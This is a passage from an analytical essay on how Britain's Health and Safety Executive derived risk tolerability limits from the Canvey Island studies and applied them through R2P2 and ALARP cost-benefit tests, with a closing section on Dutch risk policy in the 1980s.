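HSE gave the work to the Safety and Reliability Directorate of the UK Atomic Energy Authority. When the report came out in June 1978, Albert Booth, the Employment Secretary, said it was the first such inquiry in Britain and probably in the world (Hansard, 1978).

The team visited each plant, worked out what could go wrong, and estimated how likely each accident was and how many casualties it would cause. They also looked at ships, pipelines, trains and road tankers, and at whether an accident at one plant could set off another. HSE told them to err on the side of pessimism. Residents could send in their concerns, and many did. The local Conservative association listed ten possible interactions between plants that it wanted the team to check.

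Braine went through the findings in a Commons debate that August (Hansard, 1978). No company in the area had systematically examined the few serious accidents that might harm people outside its site. The methane terminal accounted for about a third of the total risk from existing plants. By Braine's account, residents were three times more at risk than people elsewhere in the country, and the proposed improvements would cut the risk by half, or perhaps three-quarters.

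The improvements were mostly ordinary engineering. The team wanted higher containment walls around the tank farms, water sprays to dilute any hydrogen fluoride that escaped, and strict enforcement of an 8-knot speed limit for ships. They also suggested that British Gas empty a pipeline carrying liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), which it agreed to do. British Gas later planned to cut its LPG stock from over 12,000 tons to about 3,000, according to Hansard's *Canvey Island and Thurrock*.

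HSE concluded that none of the existing plants needed to close if these changes went ahead, and that the new refineries could be built if they met its requirements. Braine called the second conclusion "lunatic". HSE reasoned that a well-designed refinery would add little to the total risk, and it may well have been right. But whether a small addition was reasonable depended on whether the existing risk was reasonable, and the residents had never agreed to the existing risk.

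Braine also complained that HSE had averaged the risk over an area nine miles long, which hid the danger to families beside the terminal. Guy Barnett, a junior environment minister, partly answered this by saying that the team had assessed particular districts, five of them on Canvey and all fairly close to the plants. Braine's argument about evacuation was stronger. The main advice for most of the possible disasters was to stay indoors and shut the windows, and he asked who would have time to give people this advice once a gas cloud was moving.

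HSE commissioned further work after critics questioned both the method and the size of the estimated risks. In the second report, published in 1981, the assessors revised the method and estimated somewhat lower risks, according to GlobalSpec's *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, an engineering handbook. The estimates therefore fell partly because of safety improvements, such as emptying a pipeline, and partly because the assessors replaced pessimistic assumptions with more realistic ones, which did not make residents any safer. In 1992, HSE attributed the lower figure to the safety improvements and did not mention the change of method.

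The resulting figure was a chance of about 1 in 5,000 a year of a major accident that could cause more than 1,500 casualties, a term that can include the injured as well as the dead.

Meanwhile, events at the terminal gave some reason to doubt such a definite figure. In February 1978 the Commons had heard that HSE was satisfied with safety standards there. Two years later, a former British Gas electrical engineer told HSE that the devices meant to stop the LNG tanks from overfilling were defective. Inspectors found that the high-level alarm was not working on five of the six tanks, and nobody knew for how long, as the minister Patrick Mayhew admitted in Hansard (1980). The site had had no resident electrical engineer for five months. HSE served three enforcement notices, and British Gas complied with the last on 1 May 1981, according to Hansard (1981).

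Risk calculations allow for equipment failure, but they usually assume that the equipment is looked after. Even Nussey, Pantony and Smallwood, who worked for HSE and were defending risk assessment, wrote in *Health and Safety Executive's Risk Assessment Tool RISKAT* that assessors generally assume at least average management. They added that published failure rates for the same equipment can differ by a factor of ten or more. If a calculated risk of 1 in 5,000 were ten times too low, the true risk would be 1 in 500.

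### Who tolerated the risk?

HSE wrote in R2P2 that its criterion reflected the risk "society was prepared to tolerate" at Canvey. As evidence, it said that Parliament had discussed the reports and that ministers had judged that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE did not name the ministers or say when they decided this.

The parliamentary record up to 1981 is much less settled. Booth welcomed the 1978 report and repeated HSE's conclusion that the plants could continue. Mayhew told the Commons in 1980 that HSE did not have to remove every possible risk, only to judge when enough had been done, and that HSE thought the new restrictions would be enough. Neither gave a figure for how often a disaster would be tolerable.

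The government reopened the refinery inquiry in 1980 so that the inspector could consider HSE's findings. The Environment Secretary, Michael Heseltine, announced the result in March 1981 (Hansard, 1981). The inspector essentially agreed with HSE on the size of the risks and thought the proposed refinery would add comparatively little to them. But he judged it wrong for the methane terminal to stay so close to homes unless a "foolproof device" could protect the public.

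The inspector accepted the probabilities but rejected the conclusion because he was worried about what would happen if an accident occurred at all. Nussey and colleagues later praised the Canvey assessments for avoiding "sterile discussion" of the worst possible accident, but that was what the residents and the inspector cared about. A low probability is a good reason to worry less about a disaster, but it does not settle how low the probability has to be when thousands of people live next to the tanks.

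Heseltine did not overrule the inspector. He pointed out that the inquiry had not been about the terminal, ordered a full inquiry into whether to begin closing it, and deferred the refinery decision again. In March 1981, the government had not yet decided whether the terminal, which contributed a third of the risk, should stay open. Ministers may have found the risk just tolerable later, after the second inquiry.

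The residents had agreed to very little. About a thousand of them attended a public meeting in June 1978, where the report's authors tried to explain why the refineries could go ahead. According to Braine, the authors "totally failed to convince them". The district council voted the next month to oppose any refinery on the island, and by May 1980 the local authority had demanded that the terminal close. A Refineries Resistance Group protested to Margaret Thatcher, and the local MP then complained about the government's reply, according to the index to Thatcher's files in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Oil refineries in Canvey Island and Thurrock area* (2011).

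Braine was a campaigner and probably expressed the fiercest local opinion. Some people on the island worked at the plants, and he welcomed the safety improvements. Still, residents put up with the terminal because they couldn't remove it. If "society" tolerated the risk at Canvey, it did so through ministers, over the objections of the council that represented the people exposed.

### Comparing a reactor with Canvey

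HSE first used Canvey as a yardstick for nuclear power. In its 1988 tolerability document, HSE needed a way to judge a reactor accident that might kill hundreds of people. In principle it wanted to add up all the harm from every possible accident, including ruined land and economic loss, but nobody knew how to do this. It instead chose one large accident and compared it with other disasters that the country took precautions against.

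In the 1992 revision, HSE put the chance of a major accident at Canvey at about 1 in 5,000 a year. It also cited the Thames Barrier, which protects London from tidal flooding and was specified so that the chance of a tide coming over the top would be less than 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE inferred that where the country has little choice about a major risk, the country will tolerate perhaps 1 in 1,000 a year at most and aims for 1 in 5,000 if possible. It added that people might reasonably demand a lower risk from something they can refuse, such as nuclear power.

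The Thames Barrier is an odd precedent for an industrial risk. It reduces a natural danger that Londoners already faced and that nobody created for profit. Its specification shows how much flood protection the authorities were willing to build. A reactor adds a new danger, so the fact that London lives with a 1 in 1,000 chance of flooding is little help in deciding whether it should also live with the same chance of something else. HSE recognised this difference in its remark about choice, but didn't say how much lower the nuclear figure should be.

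HSE then had to choose a nuclear accident about as bad as the one at Canvey. It chose one that would kill between 100 and 1,000 people, most of them from cancers years later. It admitted that people find it hard to compare such deaths with deaths by burning or drowning. HSE matched the two accidents by judgement and showed no calculation.

Any reactor in the country could have the accident, so HSE considered all the reactors together. In 1988 it had concluded that one considerable accident per 10,000 years, from a whole programme of modern reactors, would be just tolerable. It also estimated that a programme of 20 reactors would be about ten times less likely than Canvey to produce an accident of comparable size. That is roughly 1 in 50,000 a year, well within the limit.

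The earlier calculation had taken little account of human error. By 1992 HSE had allowed for it as far as was practicable, and its estimate of the risk had risen. It now found that a programme of 20 to 50 modern reactors would be about as likely as Canvey to kill some hundreds of people. If Canvey's figure was 1 in 5,000, the risk from such a programme would have been twice the 1988 limit. The calculations were far too rough for a factor of two to prove anything, but HSE didn't mention that the new estimate might be over the limit. In the same revision, it stopped using the programme-wide limit.

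HSE explained the change by saying that nobody knew how risky future designs would be and that competing companies might propose stations one at a time. Whether the total risk was tolerable would also depend on the benefits of nuclear power and the harm from alternatives such as fossil fuels. HSE therefore preferred to limit the risk of a major accident at each plant. It gave no figure for that limit in the discussion, although its assessors already aimed to make a large release no more likely than once in 10 million years of operation at each reactor.

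A limit on each plant is much easier to enforce, because inspectors license individual stations rather than the whole programme. But the total risk grows with every station built. HSE accepted that there must be some maximum number of reactors that the country could tolerate, but it made nobody responsible for checking whether that number had been reached.

The comparison also left out the 35 or so reactors already running in Britain, which were designed before modern risk estimation. HSE described the risk from these, and from French reactors across the Channel, as "one which exists and is accepted". At the start of the same document, HSE had stressed that tolerating a risk is different from accepting it.

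### From 1,500 casualties to 50 deaths

The frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year then stayed the same while the size of the accident attached to it shrank.

| Where the figure appears | Size of accident | What 1 in 5,000 a year meant |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's nuclear document, 1992 text | More than 1,500 casualties | Estimated risk at Canvey after improvements |
| Hazardous-transport study, 1991 | 500 deaths | Upper limit for a local community |
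| R2P2, 2001 | 50 or more deaths | Limit for one major industrial activity |

The Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances, which advised the Health and Safety Commission, produced the transport study. It wanted a benchmark for dangerous cargoes passing through ports and along roads and railways. According to HSE's summary, the committee took the second Canvey report as showing where risk to a community became just tolerable, and set its upper limit at 1 in 5,000 a year for 500 deaths. The summary does not explain how the committee got from 1,500 casualties to 500 deaths. It may have assumed that a third of the casualties would die, but this is a guess.

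The committee then drew a criterion line through the point with the risk-neutral slope of −1. On that line, an accident killing 50 people could happen once in 500 years, ten times as often as one killing 500. It put a "negligible" line a thousand times lower.

The committee also tried to allow for the benefits of trade. It divided the risk at Canvey by the tonnage of dangerous goods handled there, then multiplied the result by each other port's tonnage to get that port's "scrutiny level". A port handling a tenth of Canvey's tonnage would receive special study if its chance of an accident with 500 deaths approached 1 in 50,000 a year. This was a sensible refinement, since a small port as dangerous as Canvey gives the country less in return. The committee could not agree on whether any level of national risk should count as intolerable.

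HSE called this borrowing of figures "reading-across". It argued that the practice was justified because the hazards were similar and Canvey had received so much scrutiny, including public inquiries and debates in Parliament. That scrutiny is a good reason to trust the Canvey estimates more than most, but the inspector at the reopened refinery inquiry, who broadly accepted them, still objected to leaving the terminal so close to homes without a foolproof safeguard.

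Ten years later, in R2P2, HSE applied the same frequency limit to accidents with 50 deaths. It cited Canvey as the basis and said the transport committee had endorsed the limit. But the committee had endorsed that frequency for accidents with 500 deaths. Under its criterion, an accident with 50 deaths was tolerable once in 500 years, so the R2P2 limit was ten times stricter. HSE did not explain the choice of 50 in the passage that set out the criterion.

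There are two possible explanations, either of which HSE could have published in a sentence or two. An FN curve can be flat over a range of death tolls, like the one for the invented plant earlier, so the chance of killing at least 50 people at Canvey might have been nearly the same as the chance of killing at least 500. HSE may also have wanted a stricter limit for hazards that people can refuse, as it had suggested in 1992. It said the new criterion was meant particularly for accidents "where there is some choice whether to accept the hazard".

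A second change worked in the opposite direction. The Canvey study covered a whole district with several operators, whereas the R2P2 limit applies to a "single major industrial activity", such as all the units that one company controls on one site. Each company in an industrial area could therefore have the allowance that had once covered the whole area. Five neighbouring companies, each just within the limit, could together expose a town to a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of an accident that kills 50 people. The smaller death toll in the R2P2 limit partly offsets this, but HSE did not discuss the trade-off.

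*Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) noted that R2P2 gives only a single point. Companies therefore could not tell from it what limit applied to 10 deaths or 200. HSE filled this gap with guidance for its own inspectors, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it has since withdrawn. The guidance again assumed a slope of −1, which makes the limit for 500 deaths 1 in 50,000 a year. It put the broadly acceptable boundary a hundred times below the limit, whereas the transport committee had put it a thousand times below.

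HSE also softened the consequences of exceeding the limit. R2P2 calls a risk above the limit "intolerable", but the guidance called the same region "uncomfortably high" and told inspectors that HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. Companies were to make cheap improvements voluntarily and wait for old plant to wear out before making expensive ones.

### Does one tolerated site justify a limit for others?

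The argument from Canvey is strongest as an argument about equal treatment. If the government will not let the people of Canvey face more than a certain risk, it would be unfair to let people in another town face more. The transport committee reasoned along these lines when it used Canvey to ensure that no community beside a major road or railway was worse off than Canvey.

But a precedent can justify a limit only if the original decision was sound, and Canvey was an extreme case. Booth called the area "in many respects unique", and Braine said that no other place in Britain had so many people living with so many hazards. A limit taken from such a case has the same weakness as the workers' limit, which HSE took from the most dangerous ordinary jobs.

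The Canvey limit was also inferred from plants that already existed. Closing the terminal would have meant replacing part of the national gas supply and possibly paying compensation. By letting it stay open, ministers showed that they thought the risk was worth running to avoid those costs, but not that they would have allowed the terminal to be built there in the first place. Refusing a new plant usually costs far less, so a new plant should have to meet a stricter limit than one inferred from an old plant that was expensive to move.

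HSE accepted this reasoning when the new development was housing. In the autumn of 1978 it advised the district council to refuse new planning permissions within 1 km of the terminal, where, according to Braine, 8,000 people already lived. The same reasoning applies to a chemical works that has not been built. The transport committee had used Canvey only for existing risks and populations, which is easier to defend than HSE's later use of it for hazards that people have some choice about.

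The energy company Calor later proposed a new terminal on Canvey to import LNG and store about 100,000 tonnes of it, roughly the capacity of the earlier British Gas terminal. The local MP described what followed in a Commons speech reproduced by UKOPA (2025), a pipeline operators' association. Residents formed a group called People Against Methane and signed what the MP called a huge petition, HSE and the Environment Agency contributed their views, and Calor withdrew its plans.

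## Reducing Risks, Protecting People: extending the nuclear framework to all work hazards

In R2P2, HSE mainly wanted to extend the framework it had designed for nuclear power stations to every work hazard in Britain, including those on farms, railways and fairground rides. The 50-death criterion was a small part of the document. Nuclear inspectors deal with a few dozen heavily studied reactors, but most employers have never calculated a risk of death, so HSE needed a version of the framework that would usually work without numbers.

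### Why HSE explained itself

HSE published a draft for discussion in May 1999 and the final text in 2001. It wrote in the preface that public concern about the railways, food and bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) had intensified demands for openness about how regulators decide. HSE also had a more practical reason to publish, because British safety law since 1974 has mostly set goals and left employers to choose how to meet them. An employer who must do whatever is "reasonably practicable" wants to know how much the regulator will regard as enough.

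HSE also thought the public was becoming more dependent on regulators. Someone afraid of food additives could avoid processed food only at great expense, and few people can assess a new chemical for themselves. HSE therefore wanted R2P2 both to open its approach to scrutiny and to help reassure the public. Those aims can conflict, because an honest account of where a limit came from may not reassure anyone. HSE later emphasised public perception when it wrote on its website that its procedures aimed to ensure that its decision-making "is perceived as valid".

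The draft drew more than 150 responses, many of them combining the views of several organisations. By HSE's account, most comments were favourable. Respondents accepted that the framework could apply to any industry and identified no area where the tolerability criteria would cause difficulties. Some readers had thought HSE was moving away from risk assessment, so it wrote more about how it used risk assessments. Many employers wanted to copy its method, so it also stressed that R2P2 explained the regulator's own decisions and was not guidance on what employers had to do.

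This was about six times the response to the 1988 nuclear document, and HSE reported more of what people had said. But it again did not name the respondents, and it did not describe or answer any objection to the numerical limits. Readers of R2P2 therefore could not tell whether anyone had challenged the 1 in 10,000 limit. HSE admitted later in the document that hardly anyone came close to breaching the limits, which may explain why nobody foresaw difficulties with the criteria.

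### Combining equity, cost and good practice

HSE built the framework from three kinds of rule that safety and environmental regulators use, and explained what it thought was wrong with relying on only one of them.

A rule based on equity sets a maximum risk that no operator may impose on anyone, whatever the benefits. HSE objected that regulators who use only this rule often have to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases, so they overestimate risks, alarm the public and demand disproportionate spending.

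A rule based on utility compares the cost of a safety measure with the value of the harm it prevents. It stops companies from spending large sums to remove trivial dangers. But it sets no upper limit on risk and ignores the view that some hazards are morally unacceptable regardless of cost.

A technology-based rule requires state-of-the-art controls in all circumstances. An inspector can enforce it without calculating probabilities, but it applies regardless of cost. HSE gave the example that furniture makers would have to keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory.

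In the combined framework, the upper limit is based on equity, and the ALARP test below it is based mainly on utility. Good practice, a milder version of the technology rule, applies at every level of risk. This combination resolves most of HSE's objections. Because the ALARP test considers cost, for example, furniture makers don't need clean rooms. But HSE can't use cost or good practice to determine how high the upper limit should be. A regulator who worries that a strict limit would force disproportionate spending has a reason to set it so high that few companies need to spend anything to meet it.

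HSE also argued that its tests resemble the ones people use in everyday life, where they ignore some risks, refuse others and weigh the rest against the benefits. This is true and makes the framework easy to understand, but it does not show that the framework is fair to people who live near a hazard. A motorcyclist who weighs danger against convenience gets both, but with a chemical works, the company and its customers get most of the benefit while the neighbours bear much of the danger.

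In most workplaces, good practice determines which precautions are needed, and HSE expects employers to follow it regardless of any estimate of the risk. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the employer must fit one however briefly the machine runs. In 1993, HSE staff watched the organisers set up and dismantle the rides at Pinner Fair, a street fair near London that attracts about 50,000 people. They compared what they saw with published codes, considered the opinions of residents and the police, and ranked the dangers from "very low" to "very high" without needing to calculate a yearly chance of death. The organisers adopted a series of safety measures, and HSE found significant improvements when it returned the next year.

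HSE normally assumes that whoever wrote the good practice struck the right balance between cost and risk, so it matters who wrote it. HSE's possible sources include legislation, official codes and international standards, but also guidance agreed by trade federations. With trade federation guidance, the companies that would pay for a precaution help decide whether it is reasonable. HSE said it would consider how widely the safety movement had accepted such guidance, which is a useful but fairly weak check.

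HSE had a more open procedure for setting limits on hazardous substances in workplace air. A working group assessed the science. If a substance could cause serious illness and had no known safe level, an advisory committee weighed the health risk against the cost of control. Both bodies included representatives of employers and employees. The Health and Safety Commission then published the proposed limit with its reasoning and consulted the public before approving it. Workers' representatives could therefore influence the limit before it was settled, an opportunity that the neighbours of a nuclear station did not have.

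Even so, the committee set these limits for all employers at the level that was reasonably practicable in the work where exposure was hardest to control, much as the most dangerous ordinary jobs had determined the 1 in 1,000 limit for workers. HSE then treated any exposure above the limit as intolerable. Employers in other work had to reduce exposure further where they reasonably could.

HSE's examples of refusing a hazard altogether are not based on the numerical limits either. HSE would not license the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, because in some conditions a loss of liquid coolant speeds up the nuclear reaction. British law also banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent cause of cancer that is very hard to contain. The Commission kept that ban because alternatives existed and controlling the chemical would take disproportionate effort. These are good reasons, but they concern engineering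 and cost, whereas HSE had said that equity applies in the unacceptable region.

### When public concern overrides the average

HSE used "societal concerns" to mean the reactions a hazard could provoke across society, including a loss of trust in the company, the regulator or the government. HSE thought these concerns were more likely when an accident could kill many people, when the danger was hard to judge, when it threatened children or future generations, or when some people bore more of the risk than others. A hazard that kills people one at a time can therefore raise societal concerns too.

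In one of its examples, gas, HSE wrote that societal concerns in effect "override averaged numerical considerations". In the late 1990s, gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide poisoning killed about 1 person in 1.5 million each year, averaged over the whole population, which is below the level at which HSE usually stops asking for improvements. HSE still took enforcement action and publicised the need for annual checks, because some landlords were endangering their tenants, many of them young, by avoiding the cost of simple heater checks.

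HSE was right to act, but it hardly needed societal concerns to justify it, because the national average was the wrong figure to use. If 2% of the population lived with neglected heaters and suffered all the deaths, their risk would be about 1 in 30,000 a year. That is well inside the tolerable region, where HSE would expect landlords to take cheap precautions. HSE's usual method of considering the most exposed hypothetical person would have led to the same conclusion.

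In 1993 four young people died while canoeing in Lyme Bay, on the south coast of England. Ministers asked the Health and Safety Commission to consult on licensing companies that offer activities such as caving, climbing and water sports. The Commission acknowledged in its consultation paper that the historical risk of death was low, and that the state normally reserved licensing for hazards such as explosives, asbestos and nuclear plants. Respondents wanted licensing anyway, and it began in 1996. According to HSE's summary, they expected organisations to take very great care when leading young people through challenges the young people would not otherwise meet.

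This is a reasonable view, since a parent can't easily check the instructor or the equipment. The decision was also made fairly, since the Commission told people the risk was low before asking what they wanted, and Parliament had passed an Act on activity centres in 1995. But HSE offered no general way to distinguish a concern like this from a brief panic. It warned in the same document that regulating in response to "transitory shifts in value preferences" carries heavy penalties, and described such decisions as "intensely political".

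Another difficulty is that HSE's definition of societal concerns includes adverse repercussions for the institutions responsible for protecting people, so a regulator could mistake its own embarrassment for a public harm. HSE argued that people depend on these institutions, so a collapse of confidence in them is a real loss. That is fair, but the definition may lead regulators to protect people more from dangers that attract publicity than from equally large ones that don't.

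Companies do not have to predict public reactions themselves. Under HSE's guidance on hazardous installations, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a company generally considers only individual and societal risk, because HSE accounts for the other societal concerns when it develops the rules.

### Limits that "rarely bite"

HSE gave numerical criteria only for risks of death. It intended them as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense, not as rigid benchmarks for all circumstances. It also admitted that the upper limits "rarely bite". The table compares its criteria with some of the death rates in R2P2.

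| Yearly risk, per million people | What the figure refers to |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Upper limit for workers |
| 115 | Death of a girl aged 5 to 14 from any cause, 1999 |
| 100 | Upper limit for the public |
| 77 | Death at work in farming, forestry and related industries, 1999/2000 |
| 60 | Death in a road accident, 1999 |
| 10 | Level above which HSE advises against new housing |
| 1 | Boundary of broadly acceptable risk |
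| 0.7 | Death from a gas incident, 1994–99 |

Farming and forestry had the highest rate of the industries HSE listed in its discussion of the limits, and even that was only a thirteenth of the limit for workers. However, the rate is an average, so it does not show how much danger a person who repairs barn roofs is in. HSE had found the same weakness in Barnes's figure for nuclear workers.

HSE wrote that the limits rarely matter because hazards near them usually provoke societal concerns, which often play a far greater role in the decision, and because most British industries do much better than the limits require. It also wrote that the limits came from the activities hardest to control and "reflect agreements reached at international level", although it had derived them differently in 1992. HSE did not name the agreements. If it meant international limits on radiation doses, the obvious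 candidate, that would support the suspicion that the factor of ten came from radiation law.

HSE acknowledged in R2P2 that standards and public expectations change over time, but it left both upper limits unchanged while everyday life became safer. When HSE wrote the 1992 text, the public limit happened to equal the average risk of dying on the roads. By 1999 the road risk had fallen to 1 in 16,800, so a plant at the limit posed a greater risk to its most exposed neighbour than traffic did to the average person. For a girl aged 5 to 14, living beside such a plant would nearly double her chance of dying that year.

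HSE defended the lower boundary by comparing 1 in a million with the general risk of death, which is about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime. That average is high mainly because it includes old age, but an extra 1 in a million would raise even the girl's risk by less than 1%. HSE added that activities with this level of risk often save more lives than they take. Electricity kills a few people each year, but it also lights homes and runs life-support machines. This is a good argument for tolerating electricity, but it doesn't automatically apply to a factory whose products don't save lives.

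The limits also can't be applied when nobody can estimate the risk. If there is good reason to think serious harm might occur, but the evidence is too uncertain for a normal assessment, HSE applies the precautionary principle. Its assessors construct a credible accident scenario, which may be the most likely bad outcome or the worst possible one, and choose controls as though it would happen. For example, HSE would assume that a chemical suspected of causing cancer does cause it, and would control the chemical very strictly. HSE gives more weight to how bad a disaster would be when it knows less about how likely the disaster is.

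### New housing near hazardous plants

HSE kept its stricter criteria for new housing near chemical plants. It advises councils against most significant developments where a resident's yearly risk would be above 10 in a million, and does not object on safety grounds below 1 in a million. Between those figures, it considers the area of the development, how many people would live there, how vulnerable they are and how long they would be exposed. It has separate criteria for places such as schools, hospitals and old people's homes.

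HSE was inconsistent about what these figures measure. In one paragraph it said its advice depends on the chance of receiving a dangerous dose or worse, but in the next it called the figures risks of death. HSE confirmed in later guidance for inspectors that its planning advice uses the dangerous dose, so the criteria are stricter than they would be if the figures were risks of death.

Because HSE only advises, an elected council can weigh the danger against the need for homes. That gives local people more influence than they ever had over the 1 in 10,000 limit, although the homes' future residents usually can't take part in the decision.

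This advice still starts from the risk to one person. In 2007 HSE consulted on whether to consider societal risk when assessing safety measures at major-hazard sites. Stanley and colleagues report that a large majority of respondents wanted it considered for both those measures and planning decisions. The chemical industry worried that overly strict criteria would put British companies at a disadvantage abroad. Eleven years later there was still no agreement to use societal risk in planning.

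### How much a company must spend

Below the upper limit, a company has to work out which further safety measures are reasonably practicable. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* includes an example of a chemical process that could explode, killing 20 people and injuring 340. Analysts estimate the chance of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 a year, or about 1 in 4,000 over the plant's 25-year life. To find the benefit of eliminating this risk, one multiplies the number of casualties of each kind by the value of preventing one, adds the results, and divides by 4,000.

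| Harm | People | Value of preventing one case | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | 360 | | £9,283 |

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the company would spend no more than £9,283. But the law lets a company reject a safety measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so HSE multiplies the benefit by a "disproportion factor". It considers a factor above 10 unlikely, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. The company would have to justify using a smaller factor.

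HSE took its value for preventing a death, about £1 million in 2001, from the appraisal of road safety schemes. HSE explained that this corresponds to an average person paying about £10 to reduce their chance of death by 1 in 100,000. If 100,000 people each paid £10, they would spend £1 million and could expect one fewer death among them. The figure is therefore the value of many small reductions in risk, not the price of anyone's life. HSE doubles the value for deaths from cancer because it believes people would pay more to avoid them, though in 2001 it was still planning research to check this.

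The disproportion factor is less well justified, and HSE has no formula for it. As a rule of thumb, its nuclear inspectors started from figures that HSE had submitted to the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. HSE's inspectors of other hazardous installations adopted similar figures. A higher factor for a higher risk makes sense, but HSE gives no reason in its explanation for choosing 10 rather than 5 or 20.

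The answer also depends heavily on the estimated frequency. If the explosion were ten times likelier than the analysts thought, the company might have to spend £930,000. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. Unless the company has already used the most pessimistic figures, it cannot make a compelling case against a measure that costs less than three times the £93,000 maximum. A £200,000 safety system would therefore remain in dispute, because it costs only about twice the maximum.

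The same method gives an awkward result for HSE's example of obviously proportionate spending, in which £1 million prevents an explosion that could kill 150 people. If that explosion also had a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year over 25 years, preventing the deaths would be worth about £50,000, or £500,000 with a factor of 10. The company could argue that £1 million was grossly disproportionate. Even with the factor of 10, if only deaths were counted, the chance would have to be at least about 1 in 50,000 a year for the spending to be required. HSE called the case obvious without mentioning the explosion's frequency, and most people living near the plant would probably agree with HSE.

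HSE limits how companies can use such calculations. A cost-benefit analysis can't by itself show that a risk is ALARP, and it can't justify an intolerable risk, poor engineering or a failure to meet a statutory duty. A company also can't use it to avoid good practice unless the company's alternative is clearly at least as effective. These restrictions probably protect the neighbours more than the disproportion factor does, because they don't depend on an estimate of a rare explosion.

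### Who read R2P2, and how they used it

HSE published an evaluation of R2P2 in October 2004. HSE's *Evaluation of reducing risks, protecting people* describes a telephone survey to establish how far R2P2 had reached among HSE's stakeholders, followed by in-depth interviews and focus groups to find out whether it made HSE's activities transparent and opened HSE's decisions to scrutiny. Rick (2004), in *Evaluation of Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, concluded that R2P2 met its objectives for most readers but met the needs of some groups better than others, and suggested presenting the material in several ways and promoting it more.

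This is decent evidence that R2P2 was clear to the people who read it. But most of them probably had a professional reason to read it, and a reader can understand a limit without thinking it fair. HSE later wrote that it would not expect the average company with safety duties to look at its web pages on R2P2. It published those pages for openness and because some safety professionals and academics found them useful.

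The wider public seems to have trusted HSE without knowing much about it. According to Personnel Today's *HSE is a bit of a mystery to the public* (2003), researchers at the University of East Anglia and the Health and Safety Laboratory found that most people thought HSE worked in the public interest. People also saw it as independent of vested interests, but many did not understand its key functions, so their trust is unlikely to have come from knowledge of its tolerability criteria.

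Engineers did use the criteria, but often wrongly. Stanley and colleagues, who are risk consultants, complained that companies take simple rules from R2P2 and apply them in the wrong context. The problem was especially common in layer of protection analysis, a method in which engineers decide, for one possible accident at a time, how reliable the safeguards must be. HSE's individual limits cover a person's total risk from a plant, so each possible accident can account for only part of the limit. If a worker is exposed to ten possible accidents and an engineer allows each one the full 1 in 1,000, the worker's total risk could reach 1 in 100.

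Other companies made the opposite mistake. They reasoned that if one person may face a risk of 1 in 100,000, then ten people may each face only 1 in a million. But the limit on individual risk stays the same however many people are exposed. Too lenient a target leaves people underprotected, while too strict a target can lead a company to buy an expensive safety system it doesn't need.

HSE is partly responsible for this. It had said that R2P2 was not guidance for companies, but it welcomed companies that wanted to copy its approach, as long as they allowed for the difference in context. It also published few other criteria for them to use. In the experience of Stanley and colleagues, major-hazard sites with their own criteria usually have to show that these are at least as strict as the ones in R2P2, so figures that HSE had called guidelines became close to a standard.

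Writers passed on HSE's figures more accurately than the reasons for them. Even Stanley and colleagues, specialists who were correcting other people's mistakes, described the individual criteria as based on people's acceptance of everyday risks such as car travel. HSE had in fact derived the upper limits from dangerous jobs.

In 2001 HSE promised to revise R2P2 as necessary to keep it "attuned to current needs". By June 2025, it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors and republishing the tolerability framework as web pages, with "no intent to change the principles". The principle that everyone is owed some minimum protection can reasonably last for decades, but there is less reason to keep the figure of 1 in 10,000 that long, because HSE chose it when British roads and workplaces were considerably more dangerous than they were even in 2001.

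## The Dutch limits of the 1980s: how numerical norms reached Parliament

The Dutch government published its risk limits as national policy and sent them to Parliament, whereas Britain's came from a safety regulator. The 1989 policy set a maximum individual risk of 1 in a million a year for people living near a hazardous plant. It also limited each plant's yearly chance of an accident killing ten or more people to 1 in 100,000, with much stricter limits for larger accidents. Officials took these numbers largely from earlier decisions about sea dikes and filling stations that sold LPG.

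### Why a crowded country calculated risk

A country with plenty of land can keep homes beyond the reach of a plant's worst plausible accident. Germany took this approach, judging plants by the effects of chosen accident scenarios, according to *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* (Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues). The Dutch had little room for that. *Risk is of all Time* (Ale, 2005) put the population density at 478 people per square kilometre, in a country with a third of Europe's refinery capacity. To allow houses within reach of a possible explosion, officials had to show that one was unlikely enough.

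Explosions killed 28 people at Flixborough in England in 1974 and 14 at Beek in the Netherlands in 1975. The Dutch company DSM owned the Beek plant and part of the Flixborough one. *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*, a history of the period, reports that the blasts did far more damage than experts had expected. It also describes a heated debate in 1975 over whether to let LNG supertankers into Rotterdam harbour, in which people imagined gas clouds exploding with the power of an atomic bomb. Calculation appealed to officials partly because they expected it to reduce such fears to a realistic level.

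A document put before the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of Parliament, in its 1977–78 session discussed accident scenarios that the research organisation TNO had worked out for landing LNG. In October 1978 two members, Epema-Brugman and Jansen (1978), called the transport of LPG very dangerous in *Motie van de leden Epema-Brugman en Jansen* and urged the government to produce a policy paper before Christmas, with the quantities in each region, a forecast and first proposals for moving LPG safely.

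The following year the prime minister, Dries van Agt, wrote to Parliament about "external safety", the protection of people outside a plant's fence. He distinguished it from worker safety, made the environment minister the coordinator for hazardous materials and announced new legislation.

Meanwhile the authority for Rijnmond, the industrial area around Rotterdam, copied the Canvey Island study. In a project known as COVO, its consultants analysed six installations to find out whether calculating the risk to residents was feasible and would help with decisions. The results looked useful, but the work was slow and expensive, so in 1980 the authority commissioned research into simpler methods, which led to a computer program for risk analysis (Schot and Stallen 1987, *Technologische risico's*).

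### What the LPG studies decided

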